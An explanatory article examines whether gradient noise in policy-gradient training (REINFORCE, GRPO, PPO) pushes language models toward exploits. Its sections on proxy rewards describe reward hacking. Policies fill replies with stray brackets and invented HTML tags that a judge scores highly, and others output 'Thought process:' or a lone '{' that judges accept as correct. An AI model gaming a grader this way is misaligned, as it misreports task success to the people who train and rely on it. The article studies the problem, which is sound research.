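# Does gradient noise steer policy optimisation toward exploitative solutions?

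## Policy gradients, proxy rewards and three kinds of variance

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. The policy is the part that training adjusts, and it assigns a probability to each action the system could take in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the whole reply, so the policy is the model itself. Policy optimisation methods change the policy's parameters directly, in a direction that raises the average reward. Developers use these methods to fit chatbots to human preferences and to train models on mathematics and code.

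The reward usually only approximates what the designer wants, and a policy can exploit the difference by producing outputs that score well without completing the task. The direction of each update is also approximate, because the algorithm estimates it from a limited sample of outputs, which introduces random error at every step. The two problems may be linked, since random error might lead a policy to an exploit that more exact updates would have missed. Testing this takes care, because researchers use "noise" and "variance" for several quantities, and one of them can rise while another falls.

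### Proxy reward, true reward and exploits

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward from the proxy reward. The true reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of the output. Nobody can supply that score for millions of outputs, so training uses a proxy instead. The proxy may be a reward model (a second network fitted to human choices between pairs of outputs), a rule (such as a program that compares the final answer with the correct one), or an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade the output). When a program or a judge checks each output, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

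One of their experiments shows how far proxy and true reward can diverge. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model acted as the judge. It was given the problem, the correct answer, and the reply with its reasoning, and it scored correctness from 1 to 5. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The replies had filled up with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly.

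The smaller model solved 3.0% of the test problems before training, 20.7% after training with the judge, and 52.1% after training with the rule-based reward. The larger model rose from 37.5% to 72.9% with the rule-based reward but fell to 1.9% with the judge. Behaviour like this, which earns high proxy reward but low true reward, is an exploit, and learning it is reward hacking.

A stronger judge does not guarantee protection. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their own training runs, which used a judge with 72 billion parameters, collapsed. The policy's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes) and were typically just "Solution" or "Thought process:". When the researchers later tested the judge directly, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67%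 of the questions in one general-knowledge benchmark. Newer judges vary widely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of mathematics problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the study's 14 test strings on at most 1.5%.

### The policy-gradient estimator

Write x for a prompt, y for an output, π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives y in reply to x, and R(x, y) for the reward. The average reward on the prompt is then

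J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The algorithm needs the gradient of J, written ∇J: the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. It cannot compute the sum, because the number of possible texts is astronomically large.

A short piece of calculus gets round this. The reward of a fixed text does not depend on the policy's parameters, so ∇J = Σ ∇π(y | x) · R(x, y). For any positive function, ∇π equals π · ∇ log π. Substituting gives ∇J = Σ π(y | x) · R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x), which is an average over the policy's own outputs. An average can be estimated by sampling. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the resulting family of algorithms under the name REINFORCE. In its usual modern form, the estimate from one sampled output is

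ĝ = (R(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the sampled output more likely. The bracket sets the size and sign of the step, so a positive value raises the output's probability and a negative value lowers it. The algorithm uses the reward only as a number and doesn't need to differentiate through the judge, which can be any black box that returns a score. For a language model, log π(y | x) is a sum over the tokens of the reply. In the simpler algorithms, the same bracket multiplies every token's gradient, so a stray HTML tag in a high-scoring reply gains probability along with the reasoning around it.

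The estimator also learns only from what the policy samples. In Lyu and colleagues' account of exploits, training can therefore reinforce a trick only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. Such samples can be rare. The researchers searched 174,760 replies from their untrained policy for 14 families of known tricks and found 19 cases.

The term b(x) is the baseline, and the difference R − b is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected update. Its contribution to the expectation is Σ π(y | x) · b(x) · ∇ log π(y | x), which equals b(x) · Σ ∇π(y | x), or b(x) times the gradient of Σ π(y | x). That gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The argument requires the baseline to be the same for every output the policy might sample, though it may depend on the prompt.

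The baseline changes the variance of the gradient estimates. Suppose every reward on a prompt lies between 9 and 10. Without a baseline, each update pushes strongly towards the sampled output, good or bad, and these pushes cancel only over many samples. With a baseline of 9.5, outputs that score below it lose probability as soon as they are sampled. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward on the prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm in early work on human feedback, trains a second network to supply that estimate, which takes a lot of memory and compute when the network is itself a large language model.

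### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares outputs with one another instead of using the second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and it is now commonly used for training on reasoning tasks. One round works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and keep a frozen copy of the current policy.
2. Sample a group of G outputs for each prompt from the frozen copy.
3. Score every output with the proxy reward.
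4. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of that output.
5. Take one or more gradient steps on these advantages, with a clip that limits how much a single batch can change the policy. The original version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which many recent systems omit.

Suppose one output in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are +0.75 for the first output and −0.25 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 gives advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

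Group sizes vary. The original implementation used 64 outputs per prompt. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes one configuration with 16 outputs for each of 24 problems, or 384 outputs per update. Another has 8 outputs for each of 384 problems, or 3,072 per update. The training procedure replaces groups in which every output receives the same reward.

The group mean is not strictly a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the output being evaluated. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, note that using it is equivalent to using the mean reward of the other outputs, except that every update shrinks by the factor (G − 1)/G. With eight outputs, the step is seven-eighths as long and points the same way, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. Dividing by the standard deviation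 is a larger departure from the plain estimator, because it gives different prompts different weights. Ackermann and colleagues omit this division and take a single gradient step per batch, which reduces GRPO to the form that is easiest to reason about, REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline.

### Three quantities called variance

Reward spread is the variance of the reward across the outputs that a policy gives to one prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call it reward variance. They point out that it equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled outputs, so it measures how well the reward separates the outputs that the policy tends to produce. Even a flawless reward has a large spread on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time. Razin and colleagues prove that learning is slow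 where the spread is low, and they warn in a footnote against confusing the spread with the variance of gradient estimates.

Random reward noise is error in the score that is drawn afresh each time and that no behaviour can influence. For example, an LLM judge that samples its verdicts can pass a text once and fail the identical text the next time. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a model to produce slides, treats each reward in a group as a fixed part plus Gaussian evaluation noise, and argues that learning becomes unreliable when the noise is larger than the spread of the fixed part. Its system adds up several separate scores so that their errors partly cancel, which reduces the standard deviation of the total noise to about 0.03. The paper calls the fixed part the "true reward", but it is only the score that repeated judging would converge on, and that score can itself be wrong.

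Gradient variance is the scatter of the estimate ĝ around the exact gradient across repeated batches drawn from the same policy. It is usually computed by summing the variances of all the estimate's coordinates, one for each model parameter. Zhou and colleagues divide the error of a GRPO-type estimate, with B prompts in the batch and G outputs per prompt, into three parts. The part due to the choice of prompts falls as 1/B, and the part due to the choice of outputs falls as 1/(BG). The third part comes from estimating the baseline, falls as 1/(BG²) and is usually small. Reward spread and reward noise can both contribute to gradient variance, but neither determines it.

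### An example with two outputs

A simple example shows the difference. A policy answers a single prompt with either A, which earns reward 1, or B, which earns 0. Its only parameter is a logit θ, and it chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the two outputs are equally likely, so the average reward is 0.5, which we use as the baseline. Both rewards differ from this average by 0.5, so the reward variance is 0.5² = 0.25.

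The gradient of the log-probability with respect to θ is 1 − p for A and −p for B, here +0.5 and −0.5. If the policy samples A, the estimate is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. If it samples B, the estimate is (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The two samples give the same update because lowering the probability of B raises the probability of A by the same amount. The gradient variance is therefore zero, and a larger batch would not improve the estimate, even though the reward spread is the largest possible for rewards of 0 and 1.

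Now the scoring becomes unreliable, and a coin flip adds 0.5 to the reward or subtracts 0.5 each time the policy produces an output. This noise has mean zero and variance 0.25. The gradient estimate from a single sample becomes either 0 or 0.5. Its mean is still 0.25, but its variance is now 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625, so its standard deviation is 0.25, as large as the gradient itself. A batch of 16 cuts the variance to 0.0625/16, or about 0.004, and the standard deviation to a quarter of the gradient.

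Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *On Training in Imagination*, a study of policies that learn inside a simulated environment. If the reward noise has mean zero and is independent of what the policy has done, the REINFORCE estimate stays correct on average. For a single-step task, the noise increases the estimate's variance by at most the noise variance times the mean squared length of ∇ log π, divided by the number of samples. In the two-output example, that bound is 0.25 × 0.25/16, which equals the figure above.

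Small changes to the example separate the quantities further.

| Case | Exact gradient | Reward spread | Reward noise (variance) | Gradient variance per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5, baseline 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| p = 0.5, baseline 0.5, noisy reward | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| p = 0.5, no baseline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| p = 0.9, baseline 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0576 |

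Dropping the baseline adds as much gradient variance here as the coin flip did, even though every reward is accurate. Estimating the baseline also adds variance. If the policy samples two outputs and uses the reward of each as the baseline for the other, half of all pairs agree and give an update of 0, and the rest give 0.5. In the bottom row, where the policy has come to prefer A, the reward spread has fallen from 0.25 to 0.09 while gradient variance has risen from zero to 0.0576, because most samples now produce a very small update and the occasional B produces a large one. In this toy case the exact gradient happens to equal the reward spread, since both are p(1 − p), which helps explain why a low spread goes with slow learning.

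Someone who logs the rewards in the noisy case will observe a variance of 0.5, which is the sum of spread and noise. They can't tell from that total how much of the variance is error, but they could find out by scoring the same outputs several times.

Finally, suppose the scoring is consistently wrong, so that B earns 1.5 every time although it is worthless. With the baseline at the new average of 1.25, both samples give an estimate of −0.125. Gradient variance is zero again, and every update moves the policy towards the exploit. Timor and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the estimate then has two terms, a variance that shrinks as samples accumulate and a bias that does not. An exploit can therefore take hold without noise. Anyone arguing against noise has to show that it makes such outcomes more likely than the proxy reward alone would.

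### How zero-mean noise could matter

Errors that average to zero, whether they come from sampling or from an inconsistent judge, don't change the expected update in a single step of the plain estimator. They make progress less steady, and larger batches reduce them. Noise can therefore change where training ends up only through the way successive steps interact, or through something the algorithm does to the estimate before using it. The possible causes are curvature, feedback from sampling, and non-linear steps.

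Curvature matters because the gradient varies with θ. In the two-output example, the exact gradient is 0.25 at θ = 0 but only about 0.20 at θ = 1 and θ = −1, so a policy that noise has moved to either side has a smaller gradient, on average, than one that stayed at θ = 0. Sampling creates feedback because the policy generates its own training data, so a chance update in favour of one output makes that output more frequent in the next batch. Practical algorithms also apply non-linear steps such as clipping to their estimates, after which errors in opposite directions may no longer cancel.

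## How large the noise is, and what batch size changes

The effect of an error in the gradient estimate depends on its size relative to the true gradient. A typical error of 0.25 is 25 times a true gradient of 0.01, but only 2.5% of a true gradient of 10. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) introduced the gradient noise scale to express this ratio as a single number, and used it to predict how large a batch can usefully be. The paper derives the noise scale by calculating how much one noisy update improves the objective.

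### The noise scale and the critical batch size

Write g for the exact gradient ∇J, V for the gradient variance of a single sample and N for the number of samples in a batch, so that the batch estimate has variance V/N. The algorithm moves the parameters by η times the estimate, where η is the learning rate. Suppose also that the reward surface bends downward equally in every direction, with curvature c. To second order, the expected gain in average reward is

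η|g|² − ½cη²(|g|² + V/N).

The first term is the gain from moving uphill. The second is the cost of moving too far on a curved surface, and noise adds to it because random sideways movement also costs reward. The learning rate that gives the largest gain is

η* = (1/c) / (1 + S/N), with S = V/|g|².

At that learning rate, the gain equals the gain from an exact gradient step divided by (1 + S/N), where the ratio S is the gradient noise scale. When the batch size N is far below S, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per update. When N is far above S, further samples add almost nothing. At N = S, an update achieves half the gain of an exact gradient step. If the curvature differs between directions, the exact formula weights each direction's noise and signal by its curvature. That version takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually report the simple ratio.

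In the two-output example, the coin flip gave a variance of 0.0625 per sample, and the exact gradient was 0.25. The noise scale is therefore 0.0625/0.25² = 1, so noise and signal balance in a single sample. When the policy already chose A 90% of the time, the variance was slightly lower, at 0.0576, but the gradient had shrunk to 0.09, so the noise scale was 0.0576/0.09², or about 7. McCandlish and colleagues expected the same pattern in real training, where gradients shrink as the model improves, and found that the noise scale typically grew over a run.

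When the scoring was consistently wrong, with the worthless output B always earning 1.5, the gradient variance was zero, so the noise scale was also zero. The noise scale measures how reliably a sample points towards higher proxy reward, not whether the proxy is right.

By the same formula, matching one step along the exact gradient takes 1 + S/N updates, which use N + S samples in total. The figures below assume a noise scale of 1,000.

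| Batch size | Updates per exact step | Samples per exact step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11,000 |

Training with small batches uses fewer samples but more updates than training with large ones. At the critical batch size, training needs twice the minimum number of samples and twice the minimum number of updates. In this simplified model, the critical batch size equals the noise scale. McCandlish and colleagues also measured it directly by running each task at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate each time, and fitting the trade-off between updates and samples. For image classification on ImageNet, the average noise scale was 30,000 images and the measured critical batch size was 15,000. In reinforcement learning, the values ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 frames for Atari games and reached 24 million for the five-a-side version of the strategy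 game Dota 2. For the one-against-one version of Dota, the critical batch size was 3 million, ten times the noise scale of 300,000.

The prediction can fail by much more than that. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out that it assumes equal curvature in all directions and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whereas language-model developers usually use the Adam optimiser. They continued training from pretraining checkpoints of two open language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch whose loss after 2 billion tokens was about as low as with smaller batches. The noise scale underestimated this critical batch size by several orders of magnitude. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two quantities across 433 training runs and found that the noise scale tended to overestimate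 the critical batch size for image classification and underestimate it for language modelling and image generation. The ratio still describes exactly how noisy an update is, but it needs checking when used to forecast the best batch size.

### Learning rate and batch size act together

The noise accumulated over many updates depends on the learning rate as much as on the batch size. In plain SGD, each update adds a random displacement with variance η²V/N. Halving the learning rate means about twice as many updates are needed to move the parameters the same distance along the average gradient, so the variance accumulated over that distance is proportional to ηV/N. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves this variance unchanged, which is the linear scaling rule for SGD. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives an early formula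 of this kind, the learning rate times the size of the training set, divided by the batch size. The paper also calls this quantity the "noise scale", but it is different from S.

McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio of learning rate to batch size the temperature of training. In two runs, they briefly cut the temperature by a factor of 16. The measured noise scale rose 16-fold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A higher temperature makes the parameters jitter more, which keeps them further from the optimum. The gradient is larger there, and a larger gradient lowers the noise scale. Aach and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could change a language model's noise scale by nearly an order of magnitude. A low measured noise scale is therefore poor evidence that a run has little random movement.

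Adam needs a different rule because it divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When noise dominates, this size is essentially the standard deviation σ of the noise, which falls as 1/√N. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the gradient stays constant. After k updates, a parameter with gradient g has moved by about kηg/σ on average, and the random part of its movement has variance kη².

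If the batch is four times as large and the total number of samples stays the same, there are a quarter as many updates and σ is half as large. Doubling the learning rate then returns the average movement (¼ × 2 × 2 = 1) and the variance (¼ × 4 = 1) to their original values. The learning rate should therefore grow as the square root of the batch size. Malladi and colleagues' full rule also adjusts Adam's averaging constants, and their analysis requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient. In their tests on a small image-classification task, a 32-fold increase in batch size changed accuracy by at most three percentage points. Aach and colleagues saw nearly identical noise-scale trajectories in some language and image-generation runs when they quadrupled the batch and doubled the learning rate.

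An experiment that enlarges the batch and raises the learning rate according to these rules does not test the effect of reducing noise, because the rules keep the accumulated noise per sample the same. To reduce the noise, a researcher has to enlarge the batch at a fixed learning rate or lower the learning rate at a fixed batch size.

Some reinforcement-learning algorithms need a further correction. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022) call an algorithm batch size-invariant if changes to other settings can largely compensate for a change in batch size. Standard PPO is not batch size-invariant because it uses the same old copy of the policy to limit the size of each policy update and to correct for the age of the data. Hilton and colleagues restore invariance by using a separate copy for each purpose.

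### Noise between prompts and within them

The variance of a GRPO update is roughly b/B + w/(BG) in Zhou and colleagues' breakdown, ignoring the small error in the baseline. B is the number of prompts, G is the number of outputs per prompt, b is the variance between prompts, and w is the variance within them.

*Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this division to extend the noise-scale model to GRPO-style training. In its experiments, the within-prompt part dominated, and the relevant batch size was close to the total number of outputs, however they were split between prompts and samples. This is the expected result if the first term is negligible, because then only the product BG matters.

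The approximation is accurate only when w is much larger than b times the number of outputs per prompt. Going from 8 to 16 outputs per prompt, with the total number of outputs fixed, multiplies the variance by (16b + w)/(8b + w). This is a 7% increase if w is 100 times b, but a 47% increase if w is nine times b. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that using more outputs per prompt raises gradient variance when the total is fixed. Its comparison gave every prompt a baseline computed in advance from eight separate outputs, so differences in baseline quality could not explain the result. Prompts also contribute unequally to the variance. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) relates a prompt's share of the variance to the probability that the current model solves it, and uses this to decide how many outputs each prompt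 should get.

Reusing old outputs adds noise. Generating text is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on the same outputs, and the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. Bansal and colleagues model reuse as extra within-prompt noise that grows with this drift. In their experiments, reuse substantially increased the critical batch size, which they present as a practical advantage because more hardware can then work on one update. But each reused output also gives a less reliable gradient estimate than a fresh one. A critic, such as PPO's second network, lowers the noise scale, although according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) an imperfect critic can add an error that larger batches cannot remove.

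### Batch sizes from 512 to 32,768 outputs

The most detailed measurements of these effects in a large language model come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 4,853 mathematics problems. They kept the group size at 8 and varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, doubling it each time. They took one gradient step per batch, scaled the learning rate by the square root of the batch size, and measured accuracy on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

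The learning curves for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts stayed close together when plotted against the number of outputs used, while those for 2,048 and 4,096 prompts fell outside the group. The runs with 128 to 1,024 prompts each used 122,880 outputs to reach a target accuracy of about 77%, which took 120 updates with 128 prompts and 15 with 1,024. The two largest batches needed 60% more outputs.

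The length of the gradient estimate is an indirect measure of the noise. Its expected square is |g|² + V/N, so while noise dominates, the length should fall as N to the power −0.5. Li and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts. When the batch doubled from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, the median length fell to 0.823 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.707.

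If the squared length is proportional to 1 + S/N, the drop to 0.823 implies a noise scale of about 30,000 outputs. That scale would produce an exponent of about −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the measured one. At 128 prompts, or 1,024 outputs, noise would account for about 97% of the squared length of a typical gradient estimate. The calculation assumes that the exact gradient is the same in every run, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Still, it suggests that individual updates in ordinary GRPO training are mostly noise, and that the model learns because the noise cancels over many updates while the small part they share adds up.

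Li and colleagues also doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate. This run needed 67% more samples to reach the target, although the true increase could be as low as 50% because of the spacing between checkpoints. By the square-root argument, it should need about 41% more, since each update makes about 1.41 times as much useful movement but uses twice as many samples. By the same argument, this run accumulated less noise per sample than its reference run. It learned more slowly but still reached 77.4%.

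Two checks make the result more general. Li and colleagues compared 128 prompts with 8 outputs each against 64 prompts with 16, and repeated the comparison with twice as many total outputs. Accuracy and gradient length were similar within each pair, which supports measuring batch size by total outputs, though only for these two group sizes. They also trained a different model with PPO and one output per prompt. Its learning curves for batch sizes of 256 to 2,048 matched, but the curve for 4,096 diverged. Its gradient length fell in proportion to batch size raised to the power −0.471.

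### A collapse at batch size 64

Some small-batch runs don't learn at all, so their learning curves can't match those of large-batch runs. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) applied GRPO to base models without instruction training, at a batch size of 64. With a constant learning rate, the policy collapsed immediately under every training method tested, from small adapters to full-model updates. Raising the learning rate over the first tenth of training and then gradually lowering it to 15% of its peak prevented the collapse. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab had reported in 2025 that constant learning rates were stable with large batches.

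Temperature could explain the disagreement between the two reports, because a smaller batch adds more noise at the same learning rate, and a schedule that lowers the rate lowers the temperature. The learning rate could also be too high for the reward surface, regardless of noise. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) derives a step-size threshold above which training can collapse, and a gradual start and later decay would help prevent that too. The two reports also differ in training length and other settings, and Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to the combination of differences.

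Their other experiments count against the idea that noise is the general cause of collapse. They trained Qwen 3 8B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small added matrix. The rank of this matrix limits how many independent directions the change can use. At rank 64, accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems was 73.1% with a batch size of 64, 8.7% with 128 and 6.0% with 256. A second random seed gave 73.8%, 8.6% and 4.2%. Training failed at the two larger batch sizes, even though larger batches should have made each update more accurate.

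Fewer updates explain part of this, because each run made a single pass through the data, with 674 updates at the smallest batch size and 168 at the largest. At rank 8, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.3%, and according to the training records the model was still improving when the data ran out. But the rank-64 model stayed near zero throughout training at the largest batch size, so having fewer updates may not explain everything.

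### Equal accuracy, different policies

None of these studies compares the policies themselves. Li and colleagues define invariance by expected performance on an evaluation, and note that different batch sizes can produce different policies with the same performance. Kazakov and Javat give direct evidence that batch size can change the form of what training learns. They measured the effective rank of the total weight change, which is roughly the number of directions it spreads over. When the batch size grew from 64 to 256, the effective rank fell from 13.8 to 8.9 at rank 64 and from 4.7 to 4.0 at rank 8. The number of updates also fell, so the drop could come from shorter training or lower noise.

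Two policies that both solve 77% of competition problems may behave differently on the other 23%. One might make an honest attempt and fail, while the other might output a phrase such as "Thought process:" that a weak judge would accept. A program that compares final answers marks both as wrong, so the accuracy curves would look the same. Neither Li and colleagues nor Kazakov and Javat counted exploits, and the matched runs in Li and colleagues' sweep were designed to keep accumulated noise roughly constant. To test whether noise leads to exploits, an experiment would have to vary the batch size at a fixed learning rate, train each run to the same proxy reward, and then score the outputs by the true reward.

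McCandlish and colleagues' derivation can't settle the question either, because it models only how noise slows progress on the training objective. They acknowledge that this leaves out any benefit noise might have, including an effect on which solution training reaches and how well that solution works on new data.

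## Minibatch noise and shortcuts in supervised learning

Researchers have spent much longer studying how noise affects the final solution in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of inputs with known answers. Training minimises a loss, which measures the model's error, and each update uses a small random batch of examples. Small batches and large learning rates often give better accuracy on new data than settings that fit the training data more closely.

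### A bias from shuffled batches

Two steps are enough to show how noise that averages to zero can produce a bias. Split a training set into two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, and let H₁ and H₂ be the matrices of second derivatives of their losses. The first step moves the parameters by −ηg₁. The second step uses the gradient of the other batch at the new position, which is approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. The total movement is

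−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

If the batches came in the opposite order, the last term would be η²H₁g₂. The average of the two terms is ½η²∇(g₁·g₂), so a pass through the data moves the parameters, on average, towards places where the two batches have similar gradients.

Infinitely many tiny steps on the mean loss, with learning rates that sum to 2η, would move the parameters by −η(g₁ + g₂) + η²∇|g|², where g is the mean of g₁ and g₂. Subtracting this from the averaged two-step movement leaves −¼η²∇(|g₁|² + |g₂|²). The two real steps therefore behave like tiny steps on the mean loss plus a small penalty that grows with the size of each batch's gradient.

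Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove this for any number of batches. Averaged over all orders of the batches, one pass of SGD stays close to the path of tiny steps on

L + (η/4) × (mean of |gₖ|² over the batches),

where L is the original loss and gₖ is the gradient of batch k. The mean squared length of the batch gradients is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of the batch gradients around it. With M training examples, batches of N and a variance of V per example, the modified loss becomes

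L + (η/4)|g|² + (η/4) × (M − N)/(M − 1) × V/N.

The first penalty comes from taking steps of finite size and is present even without noise. The second comes from the noise, roughly halves when the batch size doubles, and is zero when one batch holds the whole training set. When the batch is a small part of the data, the ratio of the second penalty to the first is V/(N|g|²), the gradient noise scale divided by the batch size. With a noise scale of 1,000, the second penalty is ten times the first at a batch size of 100 and a tenth of the first at 10,000.

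The noise penalty can distinguish between solutions with the same original loss. Suppose the full gradient is zero at two such solutions, but the batch gradients are +0.1 and −0.1 at one and +1 and −1 at the other. At a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty is 0.00025 at the first and 0.025 at the second, so it favours the first, where the batch gradients differ less. If both solutions fit every example perfectly, the penalty is zero at both because all the batch gradients are zero, but it may still affect which one training approaches.

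Smith and colleagues tested the formula by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, at a learning rate too low for the naturally occurring penalty to matter much. The explicit penalty raised test accuracy, and its best coefficient, 2⁻⁶, equalled the best learning rate for ordinary training. They also took 16 small steps on each batch in place of one large step, which leaves the random movement about the same but weakens the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%, so the benefit seems to depend more on the penalty than on the random movement.

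The theorem describes the average of many runs, not any single run, and it requires the learning rate times the number of batches per pass to be small, an assumption Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) analyses several steps on different batches and also finds a pressure towards smaller gradients and towards agreement between successive gradients.

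### What changes with fresh samples

The noise penalty depends on drawing the batches from one fixed set without replacement, so that the second batch contains exactly what the first left out. If the batches are independent, the average of H₂g₁ is Hg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss. To second order in η, the average movement over two steps is then −2ηg + η²Hg, the same as for two steps along the exact gradient. The penalty on V/N therefore disappears at this order, and only (η/4)|g|² remains.

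The same cancellation holds for the plain policy-gradient estimator. The first update changes the policy that generates the second batch, but the estimate is correct on average for whichever policy produced the samples. Noise can still have higher-order effects through curvature.

Training with GRPO falls between the two cases. Developers usually go through a fixed list of prompts several times but sample new outputs each time. In the batch-size sweep by Li and colleagues, for example, many runs made about three passes over the problems before reaching the target accuracy. Only the noise between prompts can then produce the shuffling bias, and Bansal and colleagues found that this part of the noise was small. Taking several gradient steps on the same outputs would bring some of the bias back.

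Experiments on fresh data agree with the calculation. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, at several batch sizes. Small batches often reached a better final loss when the models saw the same data repeatedly, but larger batches were better at every step count when the data were fresh or nearly so.

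Vyas and colleagues then checked whether the noisy runs had been heading for a different solution. Partway through training on fresh text, they raised the batch size from 64 to 512. The loss fell sharply, then followed a time-shifted version of the loss curve from a run that had used large batches from the start. The two models' predictions also converged. At equal loss, they differed about as much as those of two large-batch runs with different random seeds. The researchers conclude that noise on fresh data affects the speed of training but hardly changes its path.

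This is good evidence against a general bias, but an average over all predictions could miss a behaviour that appears on few inputs. The models also had no influence on their training data, whereas in reinforcement learning a chance update changes what the policy samples next.

Shigida and Yu (2025), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Accumulation in RLHF*, apply Smith and colleagues' calculation to GRPO-style updates, grouping outputs by whether their advantage is positive or negative. Alternating between the two groups produces a bias that depends on how well their gradients align, and combining them in one update removes it. In a preliminary test with Llama3-8B-Instruct, training diverged with combined updates but not with alternating ones. But the alternating run also used half the learning rate, which could explain the difference. The solutions also came from a teacher model rather than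 the policy.

### Noise and simpler networks

Noise can also push a network towards using fewer of its parts. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study regions of parameter space that SGD can't leave once it has entered them. For example, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero too, so the neuron stays dead. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical.

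Near such a region, the noise shrinks along with the weights, so it acts like multiplying each weight by a random factor. Suppose each update multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1, but one update of each kind leaves 0.75 of the weight, so over many updates a typical weight shrinks towards zero. The gradient may push the weight away from zero, but the weight stays away from zero only if that push is strong enough.

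In an analysis of a two-layer linear network, a pattern in the data is never learned if its strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the amplitude of the gradient noise, so only stronger patterns remain. In experiments on two image classifiers, higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons, but the effect of batch size had no consistent direction.

The optimiser also matters. Muon, a recent method for training large models, rescales each weight matrix's update so that all its main directions have the same size. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise weakens this equalisation. For example, a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient gives two features with gradients of 1 and 0.1 the same step of +1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to the gradients reduces the average steps to about 0.68 and 0.08,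 because the noise reverses the sign of the smaller gradient almost half the time. The feature with the larger gradient now grows faster, and the network learns the features one after another.

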